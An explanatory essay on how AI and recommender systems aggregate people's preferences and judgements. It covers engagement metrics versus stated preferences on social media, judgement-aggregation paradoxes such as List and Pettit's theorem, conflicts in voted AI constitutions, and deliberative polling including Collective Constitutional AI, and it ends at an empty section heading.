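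More tempting videos can also be more valuable. Suppose a video's value v rises by 0.4 times its temptation p. Net value rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where engagement peaks. Engagement can be misleading even without system 1 (p = 0). If v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 0.95, the user watches 20 videos instead of 10, but her net value falls from 5 to 4.

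In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the problem can arise without a profit motive. But the result depends on treating system 2's preferences as the real ones. Someone who thinks idle pleasure is worth having for its own sake may count some of the extra videos as a benefit.

Recommending only worthwhile videos can also fail, because people may not watch them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one co-author rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

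In one model, each option has a value for enrichment and another for temptation, and people choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Leah, for example, might give enrichment a weight of 30% and temptation a weight of 70%.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Leah's choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Documentary | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Another app | 2 | 8 | 6.2 |

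If the platform recommends only the lecture, Leah leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the documentary, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 7. But if her alternative were studying for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, the documentary would draw her away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing tempting.

### Engagement and satisfaction on real platforms

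*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

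Participants rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). In Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform. The audit therefore suggests that engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, but not that the algorithm failed in general.

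Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a real platform might get different results.

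A later study suggests that some kinds of engagement are more misleading than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. The values in posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.150.

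Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. The correlation between people's own values and those in the posts they replied to was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People may reply to argue, and Epstein and colleagues note that X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They suggest that the algorithm treats arguments as a sign of interest and shows people more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but untested. The data on personal engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people, and in a replication the algorithm matched Republicans' values slightly.

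In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts but also included entertaining ones. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

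Other researchers have built feeds from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time, preferred the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. Another group of participants set up their feeds with manual controls and showed no clear preference for those feeds. The benefit of asking people what they want therefore seems to depend on the method used to ask them.

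*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which 141 people compared X's feed with one re-ranked by a value important to them. They had to identify which feed contained more posts reflecting that value. The task tested whether people could notice the difference, not which feed they preferred.

Facebook uses survey answers to help rank its short videos. The survey asks users to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta claims in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that this improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. If so, stated preferences and engagement don't always conflict. But people can regret watching a video even when it matches their interests perfectly.

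### Systems that change people's preferences

A feed can also change the preferences it measures. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not apply to every platform.

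Such changes make it unclear which preferences a system should satisfy. Suppose Leah would rate a month of documentaries 6 out of 10 and a month of celebrity clips 5. A month of clips would change her tastes, and she would then rate clips 9 and documentaries 4. Documentaries wouldn't change her tastes. A year of documentaries would total 72 points (12 × 6) and a year of clips 104 (5 + 11 × 9). A system that maximises the total of her monthly ratings will therefore show her clips, even though documentaries are better every month by her original tastes.

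Some changes in preferences are welcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better. When people change their minds because they learned something, a system can try to satisfy the preferences they would have if they were better informed. But if Leah's tastes changed through habit, neither set of preferences is better informed than the other. A designer could weigh her past, present and future preferences against each other, but this is another aggregation problem, with Leah at different times as the voters.

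### Users who anticipate the algorithm

People also change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. Suppose Leah would get 2 points of enjoyment from a clip but expects that watching it will bring ten similar clips, each of which will annoy her by half a point. She skips it because the expected annoyance of 5 points outweighs the enjoyment. The app records that she didn't want to watch the clip, although she would have enjoyed it.

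The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who misreport their preferences to change a group's decision. Leah may only want to control her own feed, but if the platform also uses a popularity score that affects everyone, she has a reason to influence the score too. For example, fans can play a song repeatedly so that the platform recommends it to strangers.

This behaviour makes it harder to predict the effects of changing the platform's algorithm. If a single view no longer affected future recommendations, Leah would watch the clip, but someone using the old data would predict that she'd skip it. Surveys don't remove the problem, because users who know that their answers affect the ranking have a reason to exaggerate. Strategic skips are also hard to count, since they look the same as any other skip.

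### When behavioural data are good enough

Behavioural data are plentiful and easy to collect. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can rate every post they see, and that answers about a few posts are hard to generalise. Survey answers also have biases. Leah might ask for piano lessons because it sounds better than admitting she likes celebrity arguments. Milli and colleagues note that economists have often trusted choices more than statements, both because of biases like this and because statements may not predict what people do.

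Surveys are also an imperfect measure of what people want. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, temptation affects people's ratings as well as their choices. They assume it affects ratings less, because people usually reflect more when rating something than when choosing what to watch.

Behaviour is most informative when people know their options, can soon tell whether they chose well, and feel little conflict between impulse and reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give grocery shopping and travel planning as cases where people can usually weigh considerations such as cost and quality against each other. A system that learns from these choices may still make mistakes, but its narrow task limits the damage.

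Some actions also reveal more than others. Following an account is usually more deliberate than watching the next video. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, only system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit shows that the user expects to benefit. It doesn't show by how much, since the two feeds with 14 videos would both bring her back.

### Why more people don't remove a shared error

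Averaging over many people removes errors that differ randomly between them, but not errors they share. Suppose each user, on reflection, values a documentary 1 point more than a clip. An impulse they all share makes their behaviour overstate the clip's value by 3 points, and each person's behaviour also has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The average measured difference will be close to −2, which wrongly favours the clip. With 100 users, the estimate will usually fall within 1 point of −2, and with 10,000 users within 0.1, so more data make the estimate more precise but don't correct the 3-point error.

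Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. If all users choose the clip but would prefer the documentary on reflection, any rule that meets the Pareto condition will rank the clip higher when applied to their choices. For a similar reason, Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't guarantee that the majority is likely to be right when voters tend to make the same mistake.

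Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators overlook certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will probably cause harm. Hiring more annotators from the same population would only reproduce the oversight. The researchers suggest choosing annotators from the groups most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

Errors that affect one group more than another can bias the result too. If Democrats are more likely than Republicans to reply to posts they dislike, a platform that treats every reply as a sign of interest will misjudge Democrats' preferences more often, even though it gives everyone's replies the same weight.

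## Can considered judgements be combined without contradiction?

A developer who distrusts clicks can instead ask people what they think after they have had information, time to reflect and a chance to hear other sides. These considered judgements may be more reliable than observed preferences, but they are harder to combine. Even if each person's views are consistent, majority votes on separate questions can commit the group to a contradiction. Other voting rules can avoid this, but only by giving some questions priority, leaving some unanswered or making another compromise.

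### How judgements differ from preferences

"I'd rather have the frank reply" reports a preference, while "the frank reply is safe" is a judgement. The speaker may be wrong that the reply is safe, and we can ask for her reasons. Her judgement also commits her to other claims. If she thinks the chatbot should give every safe reply, she must accept that it should give this one.

Judgement aggregation combines people's yes-or-no views on logically connected propositions into one consistent set. List and Pettit treat a judgement as yes or no, so someone who is 70% sure that a reply is safe can express this only by accepting a different proposition, such as "the reply is probably safe".

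Mongin (2012) points out in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that preferences are a kind of judgement. If Bob prefers one long monthly meeting to short weekly ones, he judges the long meeting preferable. He probably also has views on which meetings are more tiring or more successful. Standard social choice theory uses only his ranking, not the judgements behind it.

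### Three judges and a contract

The best-known example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
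| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But the majority view is that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable.

Kornhauser and Sager were interested in the court's choice of procedure. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. Kornhauser called this conflict the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit focused on the contradiction between the three majority views, which he called the discursive dilemma. A group can't always both follow its members' views on every question and keep its own views consistent.

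Mongin thinks these two problems should be kept separate. The discursive dilemma can arise without anyone deciding which propositions are premises. List and Pettit's version treats the law as another proposition for the judges to vote on. Mongin questions this, because the law may be a rule the judges have to follow rather than a claim they can accept or reject.

The same problem could affect content moderation. In an invented example, a platform removes a post if and only if it targets a private person and is likely to cause harm. Of 100 users who assess a post, 20 think it meets both conditions, 41 think it meets only the first, and 39 think it meets only the second. So 61 accept the first condition and 59 accept the second, but 80 conclude that the post should stay up. Conitzer and colleagues describe a similar case for a chatbot, in which majorities believe that an output is safe and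 that it is helpful, but a majority also believes that the chatbot should not give it.

With three conditions, the group can even reject a conclusion unanimously while accepting every condition. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each worker rejects a different condition, all three vote against the sacrifice, although a two-to-one majority accepts each condition.

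The votes need not happen at the same time. A political party might decide in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority in September opposes cuts to other spending, the party can't carry out all three decisions without borrowing.

### When majority voting is safe

Any two majorities have at least one member in common. Two contradictory propositions therefore can't each have majority support, because someone would have to accept both. But three majorities may have no member in common, as in the court, where nobody accepts all three majority views.

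Majority voting can produce a contradiction only if the group considers three or more propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" form such a set if the law makes a defendant liable whenever there was a contract and a breach.

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves an equivalent result about rules that connect yes-or-no questions. Majority voting always respects such a rule if and only if the rule can be broken down into requirements that each involve at most two questions. "If a post is illegal, remove it" meets this condition because it involves only two questions. "If a post targets a private person and is likely to cause harm, remove it" involves three and cannot be broken down into simpler requirements.

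### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Their theorem applies to any group of at least two people who judge at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and the negations of all three. It sets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are rational. This means that she accepts either each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts everything that follows from her other views.
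- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group's views meet the same standard of rationality as each person's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Let P be "there was a contract" and Q be "there was a breach", and suppose the three judges vote as before. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity require that only the number of supporters matters, and that the same number has the same effect for every proposition. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none.

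If a group accepts P, Q, and "not both P and Q", it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of the three, it must accept the negation of "not both P and Q", which is "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has not accepted P.

For a larger odd number of people, we can add pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. The three propositions will still have equal support. With an even number, we can divide the group equally between "P and Q" and its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

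The proof also covers rules that require a two-thirds majority, and even a rule that always sides with the minority, because it doesn't assume that the majority wins.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt. It requires the court to give all three questions the same status, so the court cannot treat the contract and the breach as reasons for its verdict. Mongin argues that the condition has technical advantages but no normative justification. However, later theorems show that dropping the requirement to treat all propositions alike is often not enough to avoid the impossibility result.

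### The connection with Arrow's theorem

We can write a Condorcet cycle as a set of judgements. Priya, Tom and Sara ranked three chatbot replies, and their rankings imply these views:

| | A is better than B | B is better than C | A is better than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | yes | yes | yes |
| Sara | yes | no | no |
| Tom | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers are the same as the judges'. The majority views are inconsistent given that preferences must be transitive, just as the court's majority views were inconsistent given the law on liability.

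The theorems are also similar, although their conditions differ.

| | Arrow's theorem | List and Pettit's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| People submit | Rankings | Yes-or-no judgements |
| Equality between people | Nobody is a dictator | Everyone has equal influence |
| Separate decisions | Each pair of alternatives depends only on views about that pair | Each proposition depends only on views about it, by the same standard for all |
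| Unanimity | The rule follows unanimous preferences | No condition |

In a 2004 comparison with Arrow's theorem, List and Pettit adapted their own proof to rankings and obtained an impossibility theorem that doesn't assume the Pareto condition. But it assumes stronger versions of independence and equality than Arrow's does, so neither theorem simply follows from the other.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and List, and by Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman. The theorem keeps universal domain and collective rationality, requires the group to adopt any view that all its members share, and replaces systematicity with independence. Independence still requires the group to decide each proposition separately, but lets the group use different standards for different propositions. If the propositions are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship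 meets these conditions. Judgements about how to rank three or more alternatives are connected this closely, so Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows as a special case.

The court's propositions are less closely connected, so the judges have an option that people ranking alternatives lack. They can require unanimity to answer yes to a question, and otherwise answer no. In the example, the court would find no contract, no breach and no liability, which is consistent. But one judge could block any finding against the defendant, and the court would deny that there was a contract although two judges believe there was one.

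### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

If the court votes on the premises, two of the judges can manipulate the verdict. In List's example, Judge 3 thinks there was no contract but sees that the defendant will lose, so she can falsely claim that there was no breach either. The court will then find a contract but no breach, and the defendant will not be liable. Judge 2 can get the same verdict by denying that there was a contract.

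Judge 3 benefits from lying only if she cares more about the verdict than about the reasons. The court agrees with her only about the breach if she votes honestly, and only about liability if she lies.

No judge can get a verdict she prefers by lying in a direct vote on liability. But a chief judge who knows her colleagues' views can determine the verdict by choosing the procedure. Voting only on liability also leaves the court without collective reasons for its decision.

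Judgements can be right or wrong, so accuracy also matters. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent. The table shows how often each procedure gives the correct verdict.

| Facts of the case | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | 83% | 89% |
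| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Voting on premises correctly identifies more liable defendants than voting on the conclusion does, but it also wrongly holds more defendants liable. When judges vote on the conclusion, each finds the defendant liable only if she accepts both premises, so a mistake about either can lead her to clear a liable defendant. The better procedure therefore depends partly on which error is worse. A correct verdict may also rest on incorrect reasons, which matters if other courts will rely on those reasons.

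Mongin imagines a fourth judge who wants to follow the precedents that the other three set. She must choose between their verdicts and their findings on each issue. A developer who trains a moderation system on the 100 users' answers has the same choice. Most users' verdict is to keep the post, but the majority views on the two conditions imply removing it.

### Priority, compromise and larger majorities

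Voting on premises is one form of sequential priority, in which the group considers propositions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one unless its earlier decisions already settle it. For the three judges, the order determines the result.

| Order of questions | Result | Majority view overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Contract, breach, liable | Not liable |
| Contract, liability, breach | Contract, no breach, not liable | Breach |
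| Breach, liability, contract | No contract, breach, not liable | Contract |

Whoever sets the order can therefore control the outcome, as with votes on alternatives that form a cycle. Sometimes there is a good reason for a particular order. List's example is constitutional propositions, which have a different status from ordinary law. But List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which propositions are more basic, since one person's conclusion can be another's premise.

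Distance-based rules produce a compromise without giving any proposition priority. One such rule selects the consistent set of collective answers that differs from the fewest individual answers. For the 100 users, the selected answers are that the post targets a private person, isn't likely to cause harm and should stay up. They differ from 118 of the 300 individual answers, while the set that leads to removal differs from 160. The rule overrules the narrowest majority, the 59 users who thought the post was likely to cause harm. For the three judges, it produces a tie between their three sets of views because all the majorities are equally large.

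The group can also require larger majorities. If every contradiction can be traced to k or fewer propositions, the group avoids contradiction by accepting only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. In the court and moderation examples, k is 3, so the threshold is two-thirds. Any three majorities larger than two-thirds share at least one member, so the group could accept three contradictory propositions only if that member accepted all three.

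With this threshold, the 100 users can decide that the post should stay up, but they reach no collective view on either condition. The three judges decide nothing, because exceeding two-thirds would require all three to agree. The threshold also rises with the number of propositions involved in a contradiction. For the earlier cycle among ten alternatives, k is 10, so each view would need more than 90% support.

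Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of people can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges can't be arranged this way. Each disagrees with both of the others on one question, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

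*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) suggests that people outside courts tend to avoid voting on connected questions and instead talk until they agree, though not always by fair means. The problem may therefore be less common in ordinary groups than the theorem suggests.

Asking for probabilities can also help, because the averages of coherent probabilities are themselves coherent. If the three judges are all certain of their views, the average probabilities are two-thirds for a contract, two-thirds for a breach and one-third for both, which are consistent. The contradiction returns only if the court answers yes to each claim with an average probability above one half and no to the others.

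Averaging experts' forecasts of connected quantities can produce inconsistent results, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows with forecasts of employment, output per worker and GDP. Suppose one expert predicts 10 million workers who each produce $50,000, and another predicts 20 million who each produce $100,000. Their average GDP forecast is $1.25 trillion, but multiplying their average forecasts of employment and output per worker gives $1.125 trillion.

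### Principles chosen by separate votes

Some developers train or guide language models with written principles, often called a constitution or model specification. A group could choose these principles by voting on each one, much as the public voted on separate statements in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The complete list might then contain conflicting instructions, even though a majority supported each principle.

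Suppose people vote on three statements about a legal but dangerous hobby:

1. The chatbot should fully answer every question about a legal hobby.
2. The chatbot should never give information that could easily get someone killed.
3. Full answers about this hobby could easily get someone killed.

One third of the voters accept statements 1 and 2, another third accept 1 and 3, and the rest accept 2 and 3. Each voter rejects the remaining statement, so each voter's views are consistent. But every statement has two-thirds support, and together the three require the chatbot both to answer and not to answer.

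A real vote would probably include only the two principles. The conflict would appear when someone asked about the hobby and the chatbot had to judge how dangerous a full answer would be. Developers can't find every conflict by comparing the principles, because some conflicts depend on facts about particular cases.

Such conflicts can also arise without voting. One person might write both principles without thinking of dangerous hobbies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between pairs of values. It linked high disagreement between models to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company wrote itself.

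To show that voting had caused a conflict, researchers would need the individual ballots and evidence that each voter's own views were consistent. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an AI constitution.

Vaguer principles can avoid a strict contradiction. If the chatbot should "generally" answer questions and "generally" avoid danger, it can do either without breaking a rule. But someone or something still has to decide which principle matters more in each case. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), annotators and training algorithms settle the conflicts that a specification leaves open.

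*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a constitution leaves undecided. It keeps the principles fixed and compares ways of applying them. In one, a language model reads the whole constitution and chooses between two responses. Others treat each principle as a voter and either follow the majority or give priority to the applicable principle with the best record of predicting people's choices. If these methods often lead to different choices, the constitution doesn't settle how to combine its principles.

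OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its sections by authority. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that when principles conflict, those from higher-level sections take precedence. This works like sequential priority, but it doesn't settle conflicts between principles at the same level. If the public voted on the principles and the developer assigned their levels, the developer would have much of the power of a chair who sets the order of votes.

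A group could instead vote on complete drafts, each already checked for conflicts, so that the vote would not combine incompatible principles. But people would then be ranking the drafts, so with three or more of them, Condorcet cycles could occur and Arrow's theorem would apply.

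## Does deliberation give better opinions to aggregate?

In experiments where people study an issue and discuss it for a weekend, they learn a good deal, and their rankings often become easier for majority rule to combine. They usually still disagree, so the group still needs a rule for deciding. Some developers now use software to collect or draft considered views, and some theorists want machines to work out what people would think after far more reflection.

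### What makes a judgement considered?

The philosopher John Rawls gave the term "considered judgement" its modern use. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside moral judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest considered judgements. In his view, each person should then adjust these judgements and her general principles until they fit together, which she can do alone.

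The political scientist James Fishkin thinks people also need information and opponents. He devised the deliberative poll, which works as follows:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend event.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each option.
3. They discuss the issue in small, randomly chosen groups. Moderators try to stop anyone dominating, and push neither for nor against consensus.
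4. The groups put questions to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with each other.
5. Participants privately answer the same questions as before.

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues describe the ideal behind deliberation as a "full-consideration" attitude, the view someone would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They assume that this view best fits the person's values and interests. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to look for indirect signs that a weekend of discussion brings people closer to it.

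### Closer to a single line

One sign that deliberation improves opinions would be that people's rankings become more nearly single-peaked, which would make Condorcet cycles less likely. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine deliberative polls that covered 13 issues. Nine of the issues concerned electricity in Texas. The other four were local taxes and an airport in New Haven, the British monarchy, and Australia's head of state.

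They measured closeness to single-peakedness as S = m/n, where n is the number of participants and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. For Priya, Tom and Sara, whose rankings of three chatbot replies form a cycle, S is 2/3, because any two of their rankings are single-peaked along some line, but no line works for all three. This is the lowest possible value for three alternatives without ties. The minimum falls to 1/3 for four alternatives and 2/15 for five.

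On average, S rose by 0.101. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and on how much participants knew at the end. The last two columns cover only the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average S before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
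| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when New Haven residents ranked four ways of sharing tax revenue between towns. The options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they had an obvious order.

List and colleagues think deliberation can help people reach "meta-agreement", which means agreeing on what they disagree about. People comparing power sources might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then place all three on one line, from cheapest to cleanest, and argue about how much clean air is worth. They don't have to agree on the best option. In these polls, agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly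 on average.

Meta-agreement may be harder to reach than this example suggests. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises an objection from *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012). Someone may accept the reasons at both ends of the line and start to care about the balance between them, which adds a second dimension.

The polls also don't show deliberation removing a cycle at the top, since every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after. The winner changed on eight of the 13 issues. In the Australian poll, 170 participants initially put a directly elected president first, 69 preferred a president appointed by parliament, and 91 wanted to keep the Queen. Afterwards the numbers were 67, 209 and 51. But when the country voted on the proposal for an appointed president in November 1999, about 55% of voters rejected it,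 so a government that had followed the sample's considered judgement would have overruled the electorate.

People who know more at the end may differ from the rest in other ways, so the table can't prove that learning caused the rise. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused it. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half taxes. In each half, most or all of the rise on taxes came around the time that group discussed taxes.

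### How listening can create a cycle

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used computer simulations to show that deliberation tends to bring rankings closer to being single-plateaued, a version of single-peakedness that allows people to have several tied favourites. But when the simulated participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tends to produce incoherent group preferences.

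In the model, participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking that minimises

w × (distance from her own ranking)² + (1 − w) × (distance from the announced ranking)²,

where w is the weight she gives to her own opinion. One way to measure distance is to count the pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose w is 0.8 and nobody may declare a tie. Priya ranks the replies A over B over C, and Tom ranks them B over C over A. This time, Sara starts with C over B over A, so B is the Condorcet winner. Priya speaks first. Sara's ranking differs from hers on all three pairs, so staying would score 0.2 × 3² = 1.8, while reversing one pair would score 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6. Sara chooses the lower score and moves one step, either to B over C over A or to C over A over B, with equal probability. Tom differs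 from Priya on only two pairs. Staying would score 0.8 and moving one step would score 1, so he stays.

If Sara moves to C over A over B, the three rankings form the cycle from the earlier example, and the group no longer has a Condorcet winner. Each person has made a small, reasonable concession, and none of them will move again because no two rankings are exact opposites.

Sahrani replicated the result with 51 simulated voters and three alternatives. No cycles remained when w was below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that started without a cycle could end up with one, but only under one of the three distance measures he tested.

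The speaking order matters too. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, simulates participants who start with random rankings and speak in a fixed order. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking is the closest to the final group ranking, or tied for closest, 54% of the time. The figure is about 25% for participants who neither speak first nor have the most influence. In large groups, the figures are about 36% and 8%.

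These simulated participants only hear rankings and move towards them. They never learn facts or hear reasons, so we can learn little from the model about a weekend of deliberation with briefing papers and experts. The model more closely resembles a website that shows people how others voted and lets them revise their answers.

### Do small groups distort opinions?

Real discussion groups may put other pressures on their members. People might drift towards the same opinion (homogenisation), become more extreme in the direction the group already leaned (polarisation), or move towards the views of men and of richer or better-educated members (domination). Luskin and colleagues looked for all three in 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants, examining 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue.

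Opinions became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but the average effect was tiny. In a group of 20, it was smaller than the effect if two members at the extremes of opinion each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups became more extreme in 45% of cases and more moderate in most others. They moved towards the initial views of their socially advantaged members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage. Participants did change their minds, with the average person's answer moving by a fifth of the scale.

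This is good evidence against strong, routine group pressure in deliberative polls. It doesn't show that people's new opinions were better, because opinions can change for poor reasons without becoming more alike or more extreme. The study also measures domination by where opinions end up, so it would not detect a group in which a few confident people did all the talking but changed nobody's mind. Fishkin co-authored both this study and the one on single-peakedness, so independent tests of his method would be valuable.

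Luskin and colleagues don't claim that all deliberation works this well. They attribute the results partly to the random groups and to the rule against votes or shows of hands during the event. They also stress that participants don't have to reach a joint decision. If organisers ask a group for consensus, its members have a reason to converge whether or not the arguments persuade them.

### A constitution written by the public

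Deliberative polls are expensive and usually cover only a few issues. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper method to collect principles for a chatbot. The project was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and statements that were offensive or unsuitable for training.

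The researchers then used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group would agree with it. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of participants. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller has the same overall support, but scores only 0.64. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

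The second statement fails despite its large majority, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the process protects a minority only if the sorting method identifies it as a group. A minority of 3% who vote differently from everyone else would be placed in one of the two larger groups and could hardly affect a statement's score.

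The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions, and trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The training was otherwise the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants may have wanted that, since someone can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to stay out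 of politics. A model can therefore follow people's principles without giving answers that match their opinions.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, so the experiment did not test this. *C3AI* (2025), which proposes ways to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

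It is also doubtful how carefully the participants considered their judgements. They read instructions and voted on other people's statements, but they had no expert panels and no discussion in which to defend their answers. Huang and colleagues recommend more time for deliberation, particularly in communities with little experience of AI.

Other developers have since consulted the public. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed parts of the document. OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on, much as the researchers in the earlier experiment decided which statements to remove and where to set the cut-off.

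### The Habermas machine

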